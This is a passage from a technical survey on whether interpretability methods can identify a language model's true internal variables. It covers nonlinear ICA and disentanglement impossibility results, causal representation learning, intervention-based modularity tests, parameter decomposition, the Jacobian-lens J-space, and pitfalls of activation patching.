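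Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains that their version adds one coordinate at a time, ranking each token's value among those of the tokens that share all the earlier outputs. This method turns any continuous data into independent uniform variables. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that this works even if the variables that generated the data were dependent.

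Non-Gaussianity doesn't help identify the true variables either. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that applying another function to each output can give it any distribution. The outputs can therefore match the distributions of the true variables exactly and still be mixtures of them.

### The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each number tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent continuous variables z, infinitely many invertible functions g give g(z) the same joint distribution as z, even though every entry of g(z) depends on every entry of z.

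One such function works as follows for two uniform variables:

1. Convert each value to a Gaussian one, so (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate by 45°, which gives (0.91, 0.91) and leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.
3. Convert back to uniform values, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

If a process generates the data from z, then undoing g and applying the same process generates the same data from g(z). A method that uses only the data therefore can't determine which set of variables is the true one.

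Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods based on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a few random variables and rebuilds the input from them. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

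However, the theorem applies to arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right variables. An analyst who fits a nonlinear decomposition to activations needs to say what that structure is, because independent outputs and a low reconstruction error are not enough to show that the variables are right.

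### What ICA returns when variables cause one another

Linear mixtures have a similar problem if one variable influences another. Suppose that

z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent, non-Gaussian and have variance one. In a language model, z₁ might measure how much a text resembles Python code and z₂ how much indentation it contains. The activation is

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = e₁(a₁ + 0.8a₂) + e₂a₂.

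ICA returns the independent noises e₁ and e₂. It gets the value of z₁ right, because e₁ = z₁, but returns a₁ + 0.8a₂ as the atom instead of a₁. It gets the atom for z₂ right, but returns e₂ as the value, which is only the part of indentation that Python doesn't predict and has a correlation of 0.78 with z₂.

In general, if z = Bz + e, where B contains the strengths of the causal links, then f = A(I − B)⁻¹e, and ICA returns the product C = A(I − B)⁻¹. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when the variables are observed directly, B can be recovered from this product if the links form no loops. But in activations A is also unknown, so any loop-free B̂ fits the data equally well with the dictionary C(I − B̂), and more tokens would not help. Later layers might use either e₂ or z₂, and the independence of e₂ is no evidence about which.

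### Contexts that change the distributions

One remedy is to compare contexts in which the variables are distributed differently. Suppose two Gaussian variables both have variance one in prose, but the first has variance four in code. Whitening the prose activations leaves the rotation undetermined. In the same coordinates, however, the code activations are stretched along the first variable's axis, which reveals both axes. If the contexts differ only in the variables' means, the shift gives only one direction, which is a mix of all the variables whose means changed.

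Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a version of this for nonlinear mixing. They assume that the analyst observes an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index, and that the hidden variables are independent once u is known. The mixing must be the same for every u and must never map two different lists of values to the same point. In the simplest case,

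log p(zᵢ | u) = λᵢ(u)Tᵢ(zᵢ) + bᵢ(zᵢ) + a constant that depends on u,

where Tᵢ and bᵢ are fixed functions and only the weight λᵢ changes with the context. Without noise, the log-densities of the data in contexts u and u₀ differ by

Σ[λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)]Tᵢ(zᵢ) + constant.

The term that describes how the unknown mixing stretches space is the same in both contexts, so it cancels. With n hidden variables, n + 1 sufficiently different contexts give enough equations to determine the values Tᵢ(zᵢ) up to a linear map.

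Under further conditions on the functions Tᵢ and on the smoothness of the mixing, that linear map reduces to a reordering, and each variable is recovered up to its own unknown transformation. If only the variances change, for example, Tᵢ(zᵢ) = zᵢ², so the sign of each variable is lost. Gaussian variables are an exception when only their means change. Their linear mixing can't be resolved, as in the linear example.

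If both the mean and the variance of each variable change, the theorem requires 2n + 1 contexts for n variables, or 2,001 for 1,000 variables. In a simulation with five variables and 40 contexts, the method's outputs had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true variables, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover them. The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem can therefore apply to continuous activations but not directly to discrete tokens.

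Time can replace a label. If each variable depends on its own past but not on the other variables, the true variables are independent at every time lag. Darmois's construction makes its outputs independent only at the same moment, so they are usually dependent across time lags. Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems that use this difference to recover each variable up to an increasing or decreasing function. They also describe an extension that lets the true variables depend on one another, as long as the dependence doesn't change with the context.

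Another option is to restrict the mixing function, but too strong a restriction rules out nonlinear mixing. For example, if small changes in different variables always move the activation in perpendicular directions, by distances equal to the changes, the mixing has to be linear. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention a result for piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

### Interventions on single variables

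*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with the idea that someone could change each variable separately. Its example is a sink and a mirror, which often appear in the same picture but are distinct objects. The paper distinguishes three kinds of intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, a perfect one removes that dependence but leaves the variable random, and a do-intervention fixes its value.

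In the Python example, changing the variance of z₁ is not enough to identify the causal link between z₁ and z₂, because independent variables with atoms a₁ + 0.8a₂ and a₂ would fit the data both before and after the change. A perfect intervention on z₂ reveals the link because z₁ then affects the activation only through a₁, so its apparent atom changes from a₁ + 0.8a₂ to a₁.

The proof compares inverse covariance matrices, each a sum with one term per variable. An intervention on a variable changes only that variable's term. If the variable has no causes, the difference between the matrices before and after the intervention has rank one and gives the variable's reading direction. If it has causes, the difference has rank two and also involves their reading directions. The differences therefore contain information about the causal order as well as the variables.

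Squires and colleagues assume that both the causal links and the mixing are linear, and that there are no more variables than observed dimensions. They prove that the variables and the causal graph can be recovered, up to order and scale, from data without interventions plus data from one perfect intervention on each variable. With soft interventions, only which variables are upstream of which can be recovered. In the worst case, failing to intervene on even one variable makes the answer ambiguous.

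Superposition violates the limit on the number of variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per variable can still be enough, but that covariances then contain too little information, so the method also needs non-Gaussianity. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies the more general case where the causal model has no fixed form and the analyst doesn't know which variables the interventions changed.

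### Sparse influence between variables

A third approach assumes that each variable influences only a few others. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) as an example of learning hidden factors together with their causal connections. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) restates a general theorem of this type for time series with nonlinear mixing.

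In the theorem, two variables within three consecutive time steps are linked if they remain dependent when all the others in those steps are known. The estimated variables come from a model with the fewest links among all those that fit the data. Blending two variables usually adds links, because the blend has the links of both. But if z₂ is linked to z₁ and to every other variable that z₁ is linked to, the estimate of z₁ can include some of z₂ without adding any links. The theorem therefore assumes that no variable has such a neighbour. It also requires the distribution to be smooth and positive everywhere, and to change in enough different ways with the values at an earlier step.

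Under these assumptions, the network of links is correct and each variable is recovered, though the variables' original order and the transformation applied to each one remain unknown. The directions of the links can also be identified if any two linked variables at the same time step have different past causes.

### Which assumptions a language model meets

| Assumption | Needed by | In a language model |
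|---|---|---|
| No more variables than dimensions | Khemakhem and colleagues; Squires and colleagues | Fails under superposition |
| Labelled contexts that change every variable's distribution | Khemakhem and colleagues | Labels for language, genre and position are easy to obtain, but a large dictionary would need thousands of contexts |
| Independence within each context | Khemakhem and colleagues | Unlikely, since related topics occur together even within one genre |
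| An intervention on each variable alone | Squires and colleagues | Absent from ordinary text |
| Few links between variables | The sparse-influence theorem | Unknown |

No language model clearly meets all the assumptions of any one theorem, but their training provides a different guarantee, because the last layer must convert its activation into next-token probabilities by a fixed formula.

### What next-token prediction determines

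Let f(x) be the last layer's activation for a context x, and let w(y) be the output weights for token y. The model's probabilities satisfy

log[p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)).

Suppose a second model with d-dimensional activations f′ and weights w′ gives the same probabilities. The right-hand side must then be equal in both models for every token. Choosing d tokens besides y₀ gives d equations, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between weights. If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), so the two activations are linear functions of each other.

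The diversity condition requires L to be invertible. Liu and colleagues trace its use for language models to Roeder and colleagues (2021) and Marconato and colleagues (2024), among others. Roeder and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to satisfy, because randomly initialised weights have essentially no chance of violating it. With 4,096 dimensions, it requires 4,097 suitable tokens, and vocabularies typically contain tens of thousands of tokens.

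Two models with identical predictions therefore can't differ by a nonlinear distortion at the last layer. But they can still differ by any invertible linear map, so the theorem doesn't identify a particular set of axes. It also doesn't cover earlier layers. Real models don't make identical predictions, which may partly explain why Nelson and colleagues still found a mismatch between two copies of Pythia-160M after applying the best linear map.

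### Log-probabilities of hidden concepts

Liu and colleagues prove that f(x) is roughly a linear map A of the log-probabilities of the concept combinations cᵢ, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't require independence or interventions, because the concepts may cause one another in any pattern.

The derivation uses two expressions for the probability of the next token. The model's formula gives log p(y | x) as a linear function of f(x), apart from a term shared by all tokens. In the assumed process, p(y | x) is the sum of p(y | c)p(c | x) over all combinations of concepts. Equating the two and subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ gives A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹D. The entries of D are p(cᵢ | y) − p(cᵢ | y₀), which is how much more probable combination i is given y than given y₀.

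This matrix usually can't be inverted. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while f(x) has only a few thousand entries. Many different lists of log-probabilities therefore produce the same activation. Recovering separate concepts would require further assumptions, such as sparsity.

One condition also seems to make the approximation less informative than it looks. Besides assuming that the text nearly determines the concepts, Liu and colleagues require log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y₀) to be close to zero for every combination c. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals

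log[p(y | c)/p(y₀ | c)] − log[p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)].

The first term doesn't involve the context and the second doesn't involve the combination, so if they nearly cancel for every combination and every context, both must be nearly constant. The relative odds of the two tokens would then hardly change from one context to another, and neither would f(x), which those odds determine. Taken literally, the condition therefore makes the formula accurate mainly when f(x) has little variation to explain. Liu and colleagues report experiments on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models that are consistent with the linear relationship and are better evidence for it than the limit in the theorem.

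### Recovering only the concepts of interest

An analyst may not need to recover every variable. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover a chosen set of concepts and leave the rest of the representation undetermined. They define a simple concept as a direction a in a hidden space, and its value at a point z in that space as the dot product a·z. The data are an arbitrary, possibly nonlinear function of z.

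Instead of interventions, they use filtered datasets. Starting from a general collection of images, for example, someone might keep mostly those that contain a dark red object. If the filter selects for value b with some independent error, the filtered density is proportional to

p(z)q(b − a·z),

where p is the original density and q is the density of the error. Dividing the filtered density by the original one leaves only q(b − a·z), which depends on the chosen concept alone. Correlations between concepts are part of p, so they cancel, and so does the effect of the unknown mixing.

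With sufficiently varied filters, n concepts require only n + 2 datasets, so ten concepts require 12. Many other theorems require a number of datasets that grows with the dimension of the whole hidden space. The result identifies each concept's value up to scale and a constant shift, but it identifies the directions only up to a linear change of the hidden space, because nobody observes that space directly.

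Filtering text is much easier than intervening on one variable, but the filter must depend only on the chosen concept and independent error. Selecting documents that contain the word "Python" would also favour tutorials and pages about snakes. The density ratio would then reflect those topics too, so the recovered variable would be a mixture.

### A temporal method for language models

Song and colleagues adapt causal representation learning to the activations of language models. For the activation fₜ at token t, they assume

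fₜ = Azₜ,  zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + … + B_L zₜ₋L + Mzₜ + eₜ.

The matrices B₁ to B_L represent the influence of earlier tokens, and M represents links between variables at the same token. The model is linear partly because nonlinear methods are too computationally demanding. In the paper's tests, one ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another couldn't go beyond 16.

The sparse-influence theorem doesn't apply here, although another version of Song and colleagues' paper relied on it. The conference version explains that a linear model can't meet the requirement that earlier values change the distribution in enough ways, because the past only shifts the averages of the current variables. It instead proves that correlations over time, together with non-Gaussian noise, identify the noises eₜ up to order and sign. Without further restrictions on the links, the dictionary A is identified only up to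 an arbitrary invertible matrix, much as in the Python example.

To remove that ambiguity, Song and colleagues add a sparsity constraint on M. They state that the variables are then identifiable up to order and scale if each column of M is either empty or has a nonzero entry in a row where no other column does. But the Python example appears to contradict this. Suppose that each variable also keeps half of its previous value:

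z₁(t) = 0.5z₁(t−1) + e₁(t)
z₂(t) = 0.5z₂(t−1) + 0.8z₁(t) + e₂(t)

This satisfies the condition, since M has only one entry. Now replace z₂ with z₂′ = z₂ − 0.8z₁:

z₂′(t) = 0.5z₂′(t−1) + 0.4z₁(t−1) + e₂(t)

The version with a₁ + 0.8a₂ as the atom for z₁ fits the activations equally well and has no links within a token, so a sparsity constraint on M would select the wrong variable. Penalising links to earlier tokens as well, as Song and colleagues do in practice, doesn't help here, because both versions have three links in total and the coefficients add up to 1.8 for the true version but only 1.4 for the other.

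In simulations with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. These simulations were built to satisfy the assumed conditions, so they don't test whether language models do. The researchers then trained the method on 50 million tokens' worth of activations from Pythia-160M. On SAEBench, it performed about as well as ordinary SAEs:

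| Measure | Temporal method | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | 0.0108 | 0.0110 | 0.0097 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.714 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0139 | 0.0141 | 0.0280 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions (higher is better) | 0.688 | 0.679 | 0.682 |

The method also found plausible links, such as one from a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed" in court documents. Song and colleagues scored each link by dividing its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. In legal text, the strongest link scored 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on the values of an ordinary SAE. A sparsity penalty raises this score by shrinking the other coefficients, so a regression with the same penalty would be a fairer comparison.

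The theorem allows no more variables than dimensions, so it doesn't cover most of these examples, which come from a dictionary of 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. The links also aren't causal steps inside the model. A transformer passes information between tokens only on the way from one layer to the next, so changing the activation at "appeals" can't affect the activation at "affirmed" in the same layer. The link describes a regularity in how legal texts unfold, which the model may represent without computing it at that layer.

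### Text without designed interventions

The strongest theorems are hard to apply to a collection of web pages because they require someone to change one hidden variable at a time. A change of author, genre or subject usually affects many variables together.

Joshi and colleagues argue that natural variation can still be enough to identify some concepts. Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the changes vary enough across pairs, it identifies the concepts that changed, up to order and scale, even if no pair isolates a single concept. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them.

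In their view, which variables can be identified therefore depends on the interactions available. For example, a magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The results on auxiliary variables and filtered datasets fit this view, since both replace interventions with other kinds of variation. An analyst can also create variation by rewriting texts, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative review of the same film. This changes particular words as well as the sentiment, so the analyst needs several different wordings to separate the two.

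These replies weaken the objection more for a short list of concepts than for a whole dictionary. Someone interested in sentiment can check how often it changes while topic stays the same in the available pairs, and write more pairs if necessary. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, nobody knows which pairs to write, because most of the atoms have uncertain meanings. But an analyst who already has a candidate variable can intervene on the model itself by changing that variable in the activation and running the remaining layers.

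## Testing whether a variable works as a separate causal part

Changing a variable inside the model tests its causal modularity, the property that one part can change without altering how the others work. The test comes from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, where a mechanism is the rule that determines a variable's value from the values of its causes. According to Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changing one mechanism neither changes the others nor gives information about them.

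The principle is about rules, so changing one variable can still affect the values of others. Suppose a network detects that a text is Python code and uses this to predict indentation. Switching off the Python variable should change the predicted indentation, but not how the network tracks whether a quotation is still open. The analyst has to decide in advance which effects are consequences of the variable and which would be side effects.

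### Running the test

For a candidate with atom a and value z, the test has five steps:

1. Choose some inputs on which the variable should matter and some on which it should not.
2. Replace the activation f with f + δa to raise the variable by δ, or with f − za to delete it, and run the remaining layers.
3. Measure the intended effect, such as the change in the probability of a particular word.
4. Measure the side effects, such as changes in unrelated predictions or in the performance of other tasks.
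5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random directions, moving the activation by the same distance each time.

The random directions are necessary because any large enough push disrupts a network. Other atoms from the same dictionary make a stricter control.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) atoms that line up with the embedding of one word. They deleted each atom wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. As controls, they deleted other atoms from the same SAE with similar average values. Deleting the single-word atoms lowered the score significantly more than deleting the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The score covers only the target word, so it doesn't measure side effects.

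A small effect doesn't prove that the network ignores a variable, because several atoms may carry the same information. Cho and colleagues checked for this by reading the word's rank from the same layer after the deletion. With LlamaScope SAEs, the rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96–98% of atoms, compared with 62–71% for most of the Gemma SAEs. The LlamaScope SAEs belong to different models, so this gap could come from the models as well as the dictionaries. But when the researchers compared two families of SAE on the same Gemma models, using 627 matched tokens, the effects on later layers still differed. An analyst who switches dictionaries should therefore repeat the test.

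### How overlapping atoms interfere

Side effects can arise from geometry alone. Suppose two atoms of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 5a₁ to the activation changes the projection on a₂ by

5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

A later layer that reads the second variable by projecting on a₂ would respond as if that variable had risen by 1.5.

The layer could avoid this by reading along a direction perpendicular to a₁. If the atoms are linearly independent, every variable has a reading direction perpendicular to all the other atoms. In superposition there are too many atoms to be linearly independent, so some interference is unavoidable.

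Many small overlaps between atoms can add up. With 65,536 random atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a typical cosine similarity is about 0.02, so a push of 5 along one atom moves the reading of each other atom by about 0.1. The squares of these changes add up to about 711, compared with 25 for the intended change. But a neuron that responds only to changes above 0.5 would respond to almost none of them. The analyst therefore can't tell from cosine similarities how large the side effects will be, and has to measure them.

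Miller and colleagues derive an upper bound on the side effects for a simplified network that reads every variable by projecting on its atom. The part of the bound that comes from pushing atom j by δ is proportional to

δ² Σ (aᵢ·aⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum's average over k atoms in d dimensions is at least k/d − 1, a result called the Welch bound. For the Gemma example the bound is 27.4, and random atoms average about 28.4. Trained dictionaries often overlap more than random ones, so their sums can often be reduced, but only to roughly the random level.

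### Penalising the overlap

Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap between atoms gives cleaner interventions. They trained a 65,536-atom SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, penalizing the squared cosine similarities between atoms. They then froze the atoms, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical word problems.

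The researchers found 12 atoms for male first names and 30 problems that involve a man. In each problem, they inserted one of the names, deleted its atom's value and activated the atom for another name. This gave 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would use the new name and solve the problem as before. The new name appeared in 62.2% of cases without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy on the problems hardly differed.

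The penalty clearly made the intended change more reliable, but there is weaker evidence that it reduced side effects. The researchers measured how much of the original wording survived the swap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose slightly, from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one, but it fell to 0.746 and 0.730 at the two settings in between. A measure of how far the set of active atoms shifted showed a similar pattern.

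A man's name also doesn't affect how many pages he writes in a year, so a correct answer after the swap is an easy test. Changing the number of friends he writes to would be a harder test, because the answer should then change by a predictable amount. Since the model was fine-tuned around the dictionary, the experiment is evidence that training can make variables easier to change separately, but not that they were separate in the original Gemma.

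### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists have a stricter standard for separate parts, called double dissociation. Damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. A single dissociation, which shows only the first of these results, is weaker evidence because the impaired function may be easier to disrupt.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this standard to subspaces. They delete the subspace for each of two tasks in turn and compute

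DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task each deletion targets, and c₁ and c₂ are the collateral drops on the other task. If the targeted drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the collateral drops are 0.05 and 0.1, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The recurrent networks had 256 units, and each learned 11 simple tasks. One task required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the tanh activation function, assigning whole neurons to these two tasks gave an index of 0.00, and a learned reassignment gave only 0.08. Rotating the axes raised the index to 0.37, and a general invertible linear map raised it to 0.47. The division of labour was therefore clear in other axes but not detectable in individual neurons.

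A linear map can succeed where a rotation fails because the variables' atoms need not be perpendicular. For example, with atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation (3, 1) has values 2 and 1. Deleting the first variable should leave (1, 1), but removing the whole projection on (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which has values −1 and 1. The first variable's value is now the negative of the second's instead of 0.

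Saha and colleagues found these subspaces through supervised training, fitting each map so that a linear readout from one subspace could perform the first task and a readout from the other could perform the second. The method therefore tests a guess about two named functions and can't discover variables nobody has thought of.

A flexible enough map might create a dissociation where none exists, so the researchers ran controls on ten networks trained to judge either motion or colour, depending on a context signal. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010. Pairs of the 11 tasks that share much of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the best settings.

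The motion and colour networks also show that an axis can predict a variable well even though the network's judgement evidently doesn't depend on that axis alone. Linear regression found one axis that predicted the strength of the motion signal with an R² of 0.77, and another that predicted the context almost perfectly. Deleting either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but deleting a 15-dimensional motion subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and barely affected colour.

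Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in language models but tested the result by retrieval. Sentences with similar grammar were neighbours in one subspace, and paraphrases were neighbours in the other. This shows that the information is separable, but not that a model can lose one subspace and keep the ability that depends on the other, which is still untested.

### Decomposing the weights

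Parameter decomposition looks for separate parts in the weights, which carry out the computation, instead of in the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the activation along v_c and writes its output along u_c. The matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

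Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want the parts to meet four criteria:

- **Parameter-faithful:** the parts add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimal:** as few parts as possible are needed on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** any set of parts that includes the needed ones produces the right output.
- **Simple:** each part contains as little machinery as possible.

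Mechanistic faithfulness is the criterion that tests modularity. Suppose two parts contribute +3 and −3 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that deletes all the apparently unneeded parts at once would wrongly count both as unneeded. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so mechanistic faithfulness counts both as needed.

There are far too many combinations to check them all. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier method that samples them at random. For each part and input, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so g stays high only for parts the output depends on. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several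 toy models.

Random deletions can hide a problem because their errors tend to cancel. Suppose 50 supposedly unneeded parts each contribute +0.1 to the output and another 50 each contribute −0.1. Multiplying every part by a random number between 0 and 1 typically changes the output by about 0.3, while deleting only the negative parts changes it by 5. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against deletions chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

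VPD needs a separate penalty for simplicity because a single subcomponent can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If both mechanisms write along u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ is still one subcomponent. VPD's penalty grows faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is needed. A merged subcomponent needed on 200 tokens has a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, while two separate subcomponents needed on 100 tokens each have a total penalty of about 1,332. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs in some decompositions that one subcomponent was doing two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of its input.

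### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Random partial deletions raised it to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance gave a loss of 2.94.

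The decomposition held up less well against deliberate attacks. The table gives the divergence between the outputs of the original and the attacked model. For comparison, the divergence between the original and a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would be at most 10.8.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
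| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

So deleting some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the result means the criterion holds only for random deletions and weak attacks.

VPD lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. Transcoders are sparse networks trained to imitate how a layer turns its input into its output. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders learned to match each layer separately. When the training objectives matched, VPD no longer consistently outperformed the transcoders, although it performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

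VPD also showed less feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces one general variable with several specialised ones. The third criterion explains why. Suppose a single part W handles two kinds of input that arrive along the same direction, and a decomposition splits it into αW for one kind and (1 − α)W for the other. On inputs of the first kind, multiplying the second piece by any m between 0 and 1 must make no difference, so

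α + m(1 − α) = 1 for every m.

This requires α = 1, but the same argument for the other kind of input requires α = 0, so the split is impossible. An SAE doesn't have this constraint because its atoms don't have to add up to anything fixed.

The four criteria can conflict, so runs with different random seeds could balance them differently. Bushnaq and colleagues compare subcomponents geometrically across seeds. This test is strict because two subcomponents match only if they both read and write along similar directions. Their cosine similarity is the product of the reading and writing similarities, so 0.9 for each gives 0.81.

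### Judging a variable by what it connects to

Before running any intervention, an analyst can also look at which later features an atom affects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent green. They are active on similar texts and promote similar words. But when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

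Their downstream connections explained the difference. The effective feature fed into others that name colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed into features for the numerical colour codes used in web design, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green. A variable that fails an intervention test on one prompt may therefore pass on another, and its connections can help researchers choose which prompts to try.

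To test this more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, then scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
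|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Using downstream connections helped, but the right feature still often ranked below others. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten groups. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

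### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Researchers can also define directions by their downstream effects from the start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this for Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the activation would alter the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each direction tracks how disposed the model is to produce its token, now or later.

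There are more of these directions than dimensions, so together they could combine to form any activation. The J-space contains only the activations that a few of them, usually no more than 25, can form with positive weights. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so an analyst who ranked directions by variance would probably overlook it.

The J-space has much larger causal effects than its share of the variance suggests. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected an item from a category, such as a sport, before naming it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They tried to swap the item for another using each part separately, with all changes scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials using the J-space part and 5%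 using the remainder.

Equal scaling makes the comparison fair per unit of length, but it enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder, so the 59% is not the J-space's share of the effect at its natural size. In a more informative test, the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed in all layers. The remainder's small effect disappeared, so the remainder had been acting through the J-space.

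In the middle layers, the next multilayer perceptron amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of individual neurons only about as much as random ones. Some of this difference is built in, because the lens is calculated through the perceptron's weights and favours directions to which they are sensitive. Some attention heads also copied J-space directions to later tokens, and copied a randomly rotated set of the same directions much less.

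A language-switching experiment comes closest to testing modularity. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, "Spanish" was readable from the activations in all of these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on it.

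This selectivity means the effect of a J-space direction depends on the task. Writing fluent Spanish must rely on information held elsewhere, so the direction is not the model's only representation of the language. J-space directions also cover only concepts that a single token can name, so many other variables may be missing.

### Interventions that work through an unused direction

An intervention can have the intended effect and still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can occur in activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input to another. It happens when the patched direction combines a disconnected component, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later computation, with a dormant component, which could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs.

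For example, suppose that a variable x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and that the output is 2f₂ + f₃. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Now take an input with x = 0 and patch in the value from an input with x = 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The two activations differ by (1, 0, 1), whose projection on v is 1/√2.
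2. Adding 1/√2 times v to the original activation (0, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0).
3. The output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1.

This is the output x = 1 would normally produce. But it came through the second coordinate, which is zero on every normal input, while the coordinate the network really uses did not change. Patching along the first or second coordinate alone would have had no effect.

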